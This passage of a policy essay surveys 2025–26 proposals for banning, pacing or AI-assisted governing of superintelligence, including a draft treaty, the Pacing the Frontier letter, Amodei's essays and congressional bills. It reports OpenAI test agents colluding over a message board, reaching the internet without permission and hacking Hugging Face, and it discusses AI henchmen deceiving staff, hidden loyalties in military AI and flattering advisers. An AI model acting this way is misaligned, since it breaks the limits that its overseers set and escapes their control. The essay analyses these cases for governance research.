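The signatories are unusually varied. They include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The institute also released a poll of American adults, in which 64% agreed with the statement's position and 5% supported the status quo, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The poll measures support for a principle, not willingness to accept the inspections, lost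 products and possible military action that a real ban might involve.

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, the policy analyst Dean Ball objected that the statement gave no details of how a moratorium would work and that one would be hard to implement. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details.

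Politicians discussed superintelligence in 2026, but few called for a ban. The House of Lords debated a moratorium early in the year, according to Rost. In January, Representative Brad Sherman held up Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Congress, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026). That summer, AI agents hacked Hugging Face during an OpenAI test. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act without waiting for another such warning.

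At the United Nations in September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). Calling for human control does not amount to endorsing a ban, and a ban would need American support.

Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, asked every country to make companies guarantee that a system is safe and controllable before they develop it and again before they release it. He also asked for a halt to recursive self-improvement. That would stop the process that drives a take-off, and nobody would have to decide whether a particular system counted as a superintelligence. If Scher and colleagues are right that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, strict licensing would have much the same effect as a ban, because no company could honestly give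 the guarantee.

### What the draft treaty would ban

Scher and colleagues supply many of the details that Ball found missing. Their draft treaty would forbid members from developing or deploying superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether a system meets that definition, so the draft limits compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. It treats any unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to build a superintelligence.

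| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Forbidden |
| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Only with advance approval and approved techniques |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Keeping a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

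Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to give written approval on site for each run in the middle range. A new technical body could permit larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars.

These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the maximum, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded the maximum. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

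The chip limit helps enforce the training limits. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years of continuous running to reach 10²⁴. Someone with the largest unmonitored cluster could therefore run small experiments, but a forbidden training run would be impractically slow.

Compute limits become less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that once took 10²⁴ operations with about 1.2 × 10²² four years later. Progress can also be more sudden. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the required operations about sevenfold by itself.

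The draft therefore also restricts research into methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, techniques for spreading training across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. Officials would class each kind of research as controlled, meaning they monitor it, or prohibited. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research, though they could still develop AI for particular uses such as drug discovery. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible partly because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers. Officials could interview them, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

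The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. Nobody knows whether that rule is constitutional. The Supreme Court might have settled the question in 1979, when the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case.

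### States that refuse

Members would by default refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to states outside the treaty. If a state still tried to build a superintelligence, members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and could not use the operation to take territory or change a government. Other members would agree not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues compare such attacks with the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025.

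A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. It could still be attacked if it then tried to build a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want stronger barriers to withdrawal because North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

The rules would be hardest to apply to the United States and China, the countries that matter most. They would initially be the only members of the Executive Council, which decides by consensus, so each could block a special inspection of its own sites or a finding that it had broken the treaty. The remaining deterrent would be the other country's willingness to attack a nuclear power.

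### Lost benefits and state power

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would sacrifice useful AI capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and end the American lead in AI. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, because regulators of nuclear power and other industries take strict precautions against much smaller risks.

Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery is an argument against a ban, since many people alive today would die during a delay of several decades. The strength of this objection depends on how much of the risk a delay would remove. Waiting forty years would not be worth it for those people if it reduced the chance of extinction from 10% to 9%. A delay that brought the chance close to zero would be much easier to defend, especially to someone who also considers future generations.

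Another objection is that a ban would give governments dangerous powers to concentrate computing in monitored facilities, inspect training runs and keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present race carries a greater risk of tyranny, because one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. To limit abuse of a ban, they propose narrow legal powers, transparency and joint control by several countries.

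That reply compares the treaty only with an uncontrolled race, but a government could reduce the power of AI companies without tracking researchers. The reply also concerns a superintelligence that somebody can control, which Scher and colleagues do not expect developers to build on the present course.

### How a ban might end

A ban that collapsed could make a take-off more abrupt. If chips and research ideas accumulated for ten years, the first developer to resume might make years of progress at once. The draft would limit this build-up by restricting research on algorithms and chips, and by letting the Executive Council cap chip production.

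But the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would leave existing data centres running. At the efficiency they assume for sixteen H100s, a centre with 100,000 of them would reach the 10²⁴ limit in less than three hours, and a hundred times that limit in about twelve days. They acknowledge that a country that broke the treaty might move too quickly for others to respond. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, such a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues rely on inspections and enforcement instead, because dismantling the chips would deprive people of existing AI. That approach is better suited to one country cheating than to a general collapse of the treaty, when nobody would be left to enforce it.

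A ban might also never end. The Future of Life Institute does not specify how broad the scientific consensus must be, who would judge it, or which public must agree. Scher and colleagues suggest more detailed conditions for lifting a ban, including a record of solving alignment problems over several years, established agreement that the methods would work on a superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project.

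The one-attempt argument makes that agreement hard to reach. A ban could give researchers the hundred years Yudkowsky describes but not the unlimited retries, because they could test their methods only on weaker systems. Yudkowsky doubts that success with those systems would carry over. If he is right, no experimental record could justify lifting the ban. But if developers could learn much of what they need from weaker systems, there would be less reason for such a long ban.

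Theory might fill the gap. Engineers can trust a new bridge before anyone crosses it because they understand the forces involved, and researchers might one day understand AI well enough to make similar predictions. Governments would still have to agree that researchers had reached that point. Under the draft's amendment rules, either the United States or China could keep the ban in place even if every other country wanted to lift it.

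## The case for governing the speed of progress

Pacing means limiting how fast frontier AI, the most advanced models of the day, can improve, without permanently banning it. Its advocates accept that governments could do little during a take-off of a few days or weeks, but they deny that a take-off has to be that fast. People at a handful of companies still decide when to start a training run, how much computing power to use for automated research, and how soon a new model may work on its successor. A government that could delay or limit these activities might keep the take-off slow enough for other institutions to work.

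Proponents of governing the speed of progress reject the premise that events would move too fast for people to govern. But pacing narrows the capability gap only if people use the extra time to learn how to align or oversee more capable systems.

### The letter from AI company staff

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outgrow anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They argued that society "may need the option to buy time", but that nobody has the tools to slow the whole frontier together. The signatories asked the US government to support an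 international effort to develop those technical and governance tools.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the developers did not ask for a stop or a pause. They also named no speed limit and no event that should trigger one. The government could grant their entire request by funding research on how to monitor an agreement, without slowing anything down.

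The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two of the company's co-founders signed, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Because leaders at both companies were involved, the letter is good evidence that rival companies would at least discuss a common limit, though it is poor evidence of a staff revolt.

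The signatories were asking a government for something their own employers could partly do. They explained that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, because each company gains by carrying on whatever its rivals do, even if all would prefer that everyone slowed. A rule that binds every company removes this problem, because no company falls behind its rivals by obeying it. The comparison to a prisoner's dilemma isn't exact, since a company that feared losing control of its own model would have a reason to slow down whatever its rivals did.

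### Amodei's route from testing to pacing

Amodei proposed three increasingly strict sets of rules during 2026. Anthropic had previously campaigned mainly for transparency laws, because nobody knew what form the risks would take and early legislation might have missed the real dangers. By June, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed regulating frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could hasten the other three. The government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks. Amodei added that AI might soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and would then need tougher rules.

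Unlike an aircraft awaiting certification, an AI model awaiting approval for sale can help its developer design the next model. Testing before release would protect customers and the public from a dangerous product, but the feedback loop that drives a take-off could continue inside the company.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gave two reasons for going further. The first was that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Chan and colleagues, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to take hacking tests separately, instead coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the company. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm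 could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators continuous access like that of employees, as banks sometimes do with their supervisors. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult.
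3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of new models, submit to mandatory outside tests and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and let the government control the pace of frontier development as a whole. The government could block training runs and internal use as well as public releases, which would close the gap in the aviation model.

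Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, quotes the details of the speed limit in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Amodei sees a wide range between ordinary uses of AI in research, such as writing code to filter data, and "full RSI", in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. To draw a line somewhere in that range, he proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before anyone could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

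Suppose a company finished such a model on 1 March and the wait was 60 days. Its researchers would have to keep using the previous model for capabilities research until 30 April. Meanwhile, evaluators could test the new model, and staff could use it for safety research. The rule would lengthen the generation time (the time for one turn of the loop) but would not limit how much each generation could improve on the last.

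Ord lists several possible restrictions, including a cap on how much capability may rise in a month, careful monitoring, and rules that keep people in meaningful control of the research. He says that governments, industries or individual companies could adopt them. One of his reasons is that if self-improvement makes each new release a much larger jump than the last, society never sees the harm that moderately powerful systems would have done, so it cannot learn from it. A monthly cap would address that problem more directly than a wait would, but people would first have to agree on how to measure capability.

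Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he thinks developers can build it safely. This last belief explains much of his disagreement with advocates of a ban. He wants enough time for careful engineering to make the risks very small, while they think nobody knows how to do that and want to stop until somebody does.

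### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry obtains rules that serve its own interests, such as rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. In September, Sacks had argued that AI companies do not need Washington's permission to slow down, as Bolt reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He wanted to discipline developers through product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause, rather than through a system of approvals, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

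Some people who favour regulation share his suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A speed limit for everyone would tend to preserve the companies' positions in the race, and in his September essay Amodei promised developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than a bill already before Congress, and thought it arguably made stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder.

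Amodei's November essay is harder to describe as capture. He wants federal law to be mainly a floor that states can exceed, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He also wants to keep existing liability, so obeying the new law would not protect a company from lawsuits, according to the passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. An industry seeking protection would usually ask for the opposite on both points. The waiting period would also burden the company with the strongest model most, because it would have to leave its best research tool idle while rivals caught up. These features make the proposal less useful as a barrier against smaller competitors, though they do not show that Amodei's motives are pure.

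Sacks is right that a company can slow down without a law. Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period, but it lasts only 14 days, less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days its chief executive recommends. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) describes the gap as a sign of pressure from investors. If so, the short wait is evidence for the letter's claim about competition, because the pressure affects even a company whose chief executive wants a slowdown.

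Liability makes companies pay after harm has occurred, but no company can pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. A developer could therefore save money by taking a small risk of an enormous disaster. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability for this kind of harm, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability alone is not enough.

### Preparing limits before anyone needs them

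A government cannot pace research it does not know about. Chan and colleagues, who include Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and academic researchers, find that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify what to report. They propose standard reports in which companies would state what share of research contributions comes from AI systems and how quickly their algorithms are becoming more efficient. Companies would also report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI workers. Economists need those figures to estimate whether full automation would make progress accelerate.

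Other reports would cover how a company decides to use a research system more widely, who supervises it, and what has gone wrong. As examples of closer supervision, Chan and colleagues point to the US agencies that oversee nuclear plants and national banks. They think the strictest duties are most justified for companies whose systems are the best at AI research or exceed some threshold of ability.

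With that information, a government could attach conditions to further progress. It might require a company to monitor its automated research properly, or to consult outsiders, before expanding it. Some tests might have to run on networks with no outside connection, so that a system could not copy itself elsewhere. Governments could also use prizes, tax incentives or grants of computing power to steer research towards safety work and treatments for neglected diseases.

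Chan and colleagues also want countries to make a take-off less likely to start a war. Countries could share reports of incidents, rehearse a crisis in war games, and clarify in advance whether they would try to deter another country from scaling up automated research. Chan and colleagues want governments to start early, partly because legal safeguards can take years to establish.

The paper offers governments options but sets no numerical limits. That is reasonable when the evidence is uncertain, but a government would still have to decide which evidence triggers which limit. If legislators did not settle this beforehand, they would be arguing about it during the take-off.

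### Plan A and a longer slowdown

The AI Futures Project supports a waiting period but wants a much longer slowdown. Using its forecasting model, it estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that both figures are highly uncertain.

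He would prefer the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. *AI 2040: Plan A* is the group's own proposal for such a deal. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race anyway, the group's Plan B would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. The aim throughout is to prevent existentially dangerous AI until researchers know with high confidence how to build it safely.

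That aim is close to the purpose of a ban, so pacing differs from prohibition partly in how long it lasts. Under Amodei's wait, companies would still train new models every few months. Plan A is based on the view that making the risk very small would take many years, even if AI speeds up safety research.

The two also differ over what governments should limit. Amodei would block models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle the disputes this would cause, and prefers caps on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Officials could apply a cap without agreeing on how dangerous a model was. But a fixed cap, like the training limits in the MIRI treaty, would weaken as algorithms improved, so governments would have to keep lowering it.

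### Three bills in Congress

By December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Status | What it would let the government do about pace |
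|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, since revised | Block a model it finds dangerous, but not set binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Hold back an advanced model until it approves the release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Representative Jay Obernolte first introduced the FRONTIER Act with audits, incident reports and uniform national standards meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Unlike the original, Representative Lori Trahan's revised version would let stronger state laws stand, as would the other two bills. Trahan's version is the least prescriptive of the three. Under it, a regulator could stop a particular model, but companies could otherwise improve their systems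 as quickly as they liked.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would slow progress indirectly. If approval took two months, customers would get each model two months later. But a licence for release would restrain a take-off much less if the company could use the unapproved model for research in the meantime. The rules on internal use therefore matter more for pace than the strictness of the test.

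Only the SAFE AI Act addresses pace directly. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. The bill has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start only 18 months after it passed, so they would have taken effect in about June 2028 if Congress had passed it in December 2026. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI systems could by then complete AI research projects that take people months. The bill's power over pace is the most relevant one, but companies might have automated much of their research before anyone could use it.

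### What would set off a slowdown, and who would decide

A fixed waiting period needs no warning sign, because it begins whenever a company finishes a significantly better model. But "significantly better" is hard to define, because companies can improve a model in many small steps, none of which looks significant alone. Lifland's estimate generously assumes that the rule applies to every step, so a rule that exempted small steps would gain less time.

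Officials would also have to decide which research counts as improving capabilities. Better code for filtering training data might make the next model both safer and more capable, and a company would have a strong incentive to call the project safety work. Embedded evaluators would help, since they could see what the project was and who was using the new model for it.

The government could block a model if it judged the risk unacceptable. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for this, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland expects the judgements to be contested anyway, but would still give the government this power because he does not trust companies to weigh the public's interest against their own. A company that challenged a decision might finish another generation of models before the case ended, so the law would have to specify whether a block stays in force during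 an appeal. If it does, an official's mistake can halt a company for months, but otherwise a company can win by prolonging the dispute.

### What the time would be for

Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then could not deceive anyone effectively or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, however, misbehave in ways researchers can study. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment. The public would also have more time to debate how to use the technology.

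By Lifland's estimates, the waiting period alone would not provide that year. An agency could lengthen it, or the government could block further training, but a longer delay would bring back the problem of foreign competition. If the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind, as Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025, the United States could delay by two to five months without an agreement and narrowly stay ahead. A delay of a year or two would lose that lead unless China also slowed down or export controls on chips, which Amodei supports, had widened it.

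Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, doubts that slowing down is enough. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 km/h delays the fall but does not prevent it, so the driver should stop. The comparison assumes that the driver learns nothing on the way. If researchers can learn from current models where dangerous capabilities begin, slowing down gives them a better chance to notice and stop. Slowing down gives much less protection if the one-attempt argument is right.

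### How governments could abuse the power

Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed law for slowing AI progress could let a government hold back every company except a favourite. That company might then gain a lead in the most important technology, and the government would gain a powerful ally. An exemption for secret military projects would have a similar effect, since the fastest research would move to where there is least outside scrutiny.

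Amodei's June proposal tried to prevent this by limiting the power to block models to the four named risks and including protection against political favouritism. An automatic waiting period for every frontier developer would give officials fewer opportunities for favouritism than a licence for each model would. But companies could evade an automatic rule more easily by improving their models in small steps, and any power that lets officials close such loopholes gives them more discretion to misuse.

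## The case for governing with the help of AI

Pacing gives institutions more time by slowing AI down. Institutions might also keep up if officials, inspectors and diplomats had AI of their own. Supporters of this view reject the premise that people can't set up anything in advance that would check and correct AI systems for them. Most add that people have to settle some matters before the take-off, because helpful AI will come too late for those or will already be working for somebody else.

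### A century of progress in a decade

The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make this case in Forethought's 2025 paper on preparing for an intelligence explosion. They begin with human research effort, which grows by about 4% a year worldwide. They estimate that the research effort AI systems can supply grows at least 25-fold a year, because the computing power companies have for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year and the work they can get from each unit of it grows about tenfold.

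If these trends last until human and AI research effort are equal, at one unit each, then a year later people will supply 1.04 units and AI will supply 25, a 13-fold increase in the total. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI would probably drive a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than drug development, which depends on slow experiments.

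To show how this would strain governments, they replay history from 1925 at ten times its real speed. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

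The replay speeds people up along with everything else, which a real take-off would not do. A closer comparison is a century of normal length in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers could help people make better use of that time, but they could not shorten a legally required delay unless someone changed the law first. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. Forethought suggests that one cause may have been a rule requiring the agency to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

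MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenges" for developments that would force people to make important, hard-to-reverse decisions. Their examples include new weapons of mass destruction, dictatorships that rely on AI, a race to claim resources in space, and the question of what rights conscious machines should have. They also include losing control to AI, but deny that it is the only challenge that matters.

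### What people can leave to later AI

Many people who expect superintelligence think alignment is the only problem worth working on before it arrives. They reason that the first superintelligence will take over if it is misaligned and can solve everything else if it is aligned. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this argument. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, for example, searching for new drugs by hand today will help only until that happens.

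By their test, people should start work early in three cases and can leave the rest for later. The first is a challenge that will arrive before AI can manage it, and the second is one where the chance to act will disappear before then. The third is work that would bring useful AI help sooner, spread it more widely or make its advice more honest.

| Challenge | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
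| Nanotechnology | Mostly later | It will probably arrive late, when much better AI can help |
| A small group seizing power | Now | AI of only intermediate ability might be enough |
| Sharing power between rival countries | Now | A country that has already won has no reason to share |
| Ownership of resources in space | Now | Early treaties set precedents, and the last major one has lasted almost 60 years |
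| Settling other star systems | Agree now to postpone it | Superintelligence could help people decide how to do it |

MacAskill and Moorhouse use nanotechnology, which would let people build things atom by atom, as their example of a challenge to leave for later. Rules written today would have to cover machines that nobody has designed, and by the time anyone could build them, AI could probably draft much better rules. They would still like a few people to develop expertise in nanotechnology, because it could affect other challenges.

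The United States and China would have to agree to share the benefits of superintelligence before either wins the race to build it. If, for illustration, each country has an even chance of winning and values a share of the world's resources at the square root of that share, then half of everything is worth 0.71 to each, while an even chance of everything is worth only 0.5. Both therefore gain by agreeing to split the winnings. Once one country has won, it has everything, worth 1, and would lose by sharing, and no AI system could restore the uncertainty that made the agreement attractive.

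An unequal race makes an agreement harder but not impossible. On the same assumptions, a country with an 80% chance of winning would refuse an equal split. But it would prefer a guaranteed 80% of the resources, worth 0.89, to an 80% chance of taking them all, and its rival would prefer a guaranteed 20% to a 20% chance of taking them all. Such a bargain remains possible until one side is, or believes it is, nearly certain to win.

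The test depends on guessing the order in which abilities and dangers will arrive. Nobody knows that order, but preparing too late is a worse mistake than preparing too early. Preparing too early for nanotechnology wastes a few years of work, whereas people who leave a power-sharing agreement too late may never get another chance at one.

### Advisers, forecasters and negotiators

The most modest kind of help is better advice. An AI forecasting system can build a public record of its predictions, so a minister can see how often it has been right. AI could also check claims in a debate and point out attempts at manipulation. In one experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. The result is only partly encouraging, because a government could use the same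 persuasive skill to spread falsehoods.

AI could also help countries negotiate. Two countries sometimes miss a deal because neither will reveal how much it would concede. Each could brief an AI delegate on its secrets, and the delegates could then bargain, output only the agreed terms, and forget the rest. Both countries would have to be sure that the delegates had forgotten. Officials could still read the final text and reject it, which makes this safer than letting the delegates sign it.

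Governments may be slow to adopt any of this. In 2025, civil servants doing sensitive work in the United States and Britain could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to revise the restrictions on use, arrange secure access and train staff before a take-off, during which a few months' delay could matter a great deal. They also suggest agreeing on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Chan and colleagues propose company reports that would supply the figures needed to check for such a sign.

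Leaders may ignore good advice even when they have access to it. Politicians can already consult impartial experts, but they often choose advisers for loyalty or shared ideology. An AI that flattered its user would make this worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want developers to decide early how AI should respond when a politician asks for something self-serving or a president's orders appear to conflict with the constitution.

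### Agents that refuse illegal orders

AI that carries out government work needs firmer limits than AI that only advises on it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law place duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights, and require developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders. Current models can read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language, so programmers would not have to translate each law into code, which earlier scholars assumed would be necessary. An agent could look up the law, reason about it and consult a lawyer in a hard case.

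The alternative is what O'Keefe and colleagues call an AI henchman, an agent that serves its user loyally and breaks the law whenever this would help and the user is likely to get away with it. In their example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner a medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. Under American law the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will usually pay. If an AI warden did the same, there would be no person to sue. The medical staff would not be liable because the AI had deceived them, and the state itself might be immune. Since punishment afterwards would not work, the agent has to refuse to break the law in the first place.

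One proposal would require anyone who wants to use an AI agent in a high-stakes government role to show beforehand that it obeys the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, add that agents should obey the law even when instructed not to. Governments could also block "AI henchmen", agents that would break the law for their users, from using large computing facilities. If private agents reliably obeyed the law too, the state would need fewer investigations and less surveillance, and could enforce its rules on many more agents than human police could watch.

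O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that the simpler safeguard of keeping AI agents out of government would work for long, because rival states would use them and because people without AI may be unable to tell whether advanced private systems are behaving well. A regulator might then need AI agents it trusts to monitor the ones it doesn't.

The proposal leaves open which laws an agent should follow and how much legal risk it may take. It also depends on solving part of the alignment problem, which O'Keefe and colleagues admit nobody has done. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts that developers can build in lasting respect for the law. Current models can discuss the law, but that is poor evidence that they will obey it when nobody is checking.

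Even a perfectly obedient agent would follow a bad law. A leader who controlled the legislature could legalise a purge and then order it. MacAskill and Moorhouse want AI to refuse to help with extreme attempts to gain power even when they are legal. Such an AI would refuse to help with the purge, but a company's view of what counts as extreme would then override an elected government's instructions. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law as the standard partly because a democratic process produced it.

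### How a small group could seize power

An aspiring dictator today needs soldiers, police officers and civil servants to cooperate, and any of them may refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues regard the possibility of refusal as an important protection against tyranny. That protection would weaken if loyal AI agents did the work instead, so giving governments more AI risks making tyranny easier.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to the leader. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into military systems, which would pass security tests and later take part in a coup. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons and hack opponents. Designing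 AI systems to follow the law is aimed at open loyalty, and would do little against secret loyalties unless auditors could find them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arrive earlier than a takeover by AI itself, because taking over would be easier for an AI system if powerful people were helping it. It is also the clearest example of a problem that fails their test for what can be left to later AI. If the people who had upset the balance of power controlled a superintelligence, citizens could not ask it to restore that balance.

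Most of the remedies aim to prevent any one person from commanding or retraining AI systems alone. Finnveden's *Project Ideas* (Forethought, 2024) suggests strict controls on who can alter a powerful model, and a right for opposition parties and foreign allies to audit AI in government, the army and the police. Opposition parties would need technical staff who could understand the audits, and few have them. Finnveden also wants developers to train systems explicitly for cases where the usual authorities disagree, such as when a president and a court give opposite orders. Otherwise a system would face its first constitutional crisis without having trained on anything similar.

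### AI as the government

Some writers have gone further and proposed that AI itself should govern. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested an "AI Nanny", a machine that would hold back the singularity, in Good's sense of an intelligence explosion, until people had worked out how to make it go well. In Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the argument has five premises:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the advance of technology.
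2. As it advances, small groups can do more damage with less skill and money.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor the dangers and prevent disasters.
4. An AI Nanny would be significantly easier to build than a machine that could bring about a good singularity.
5. A permanent or very long ban on new technology would be undesirable.

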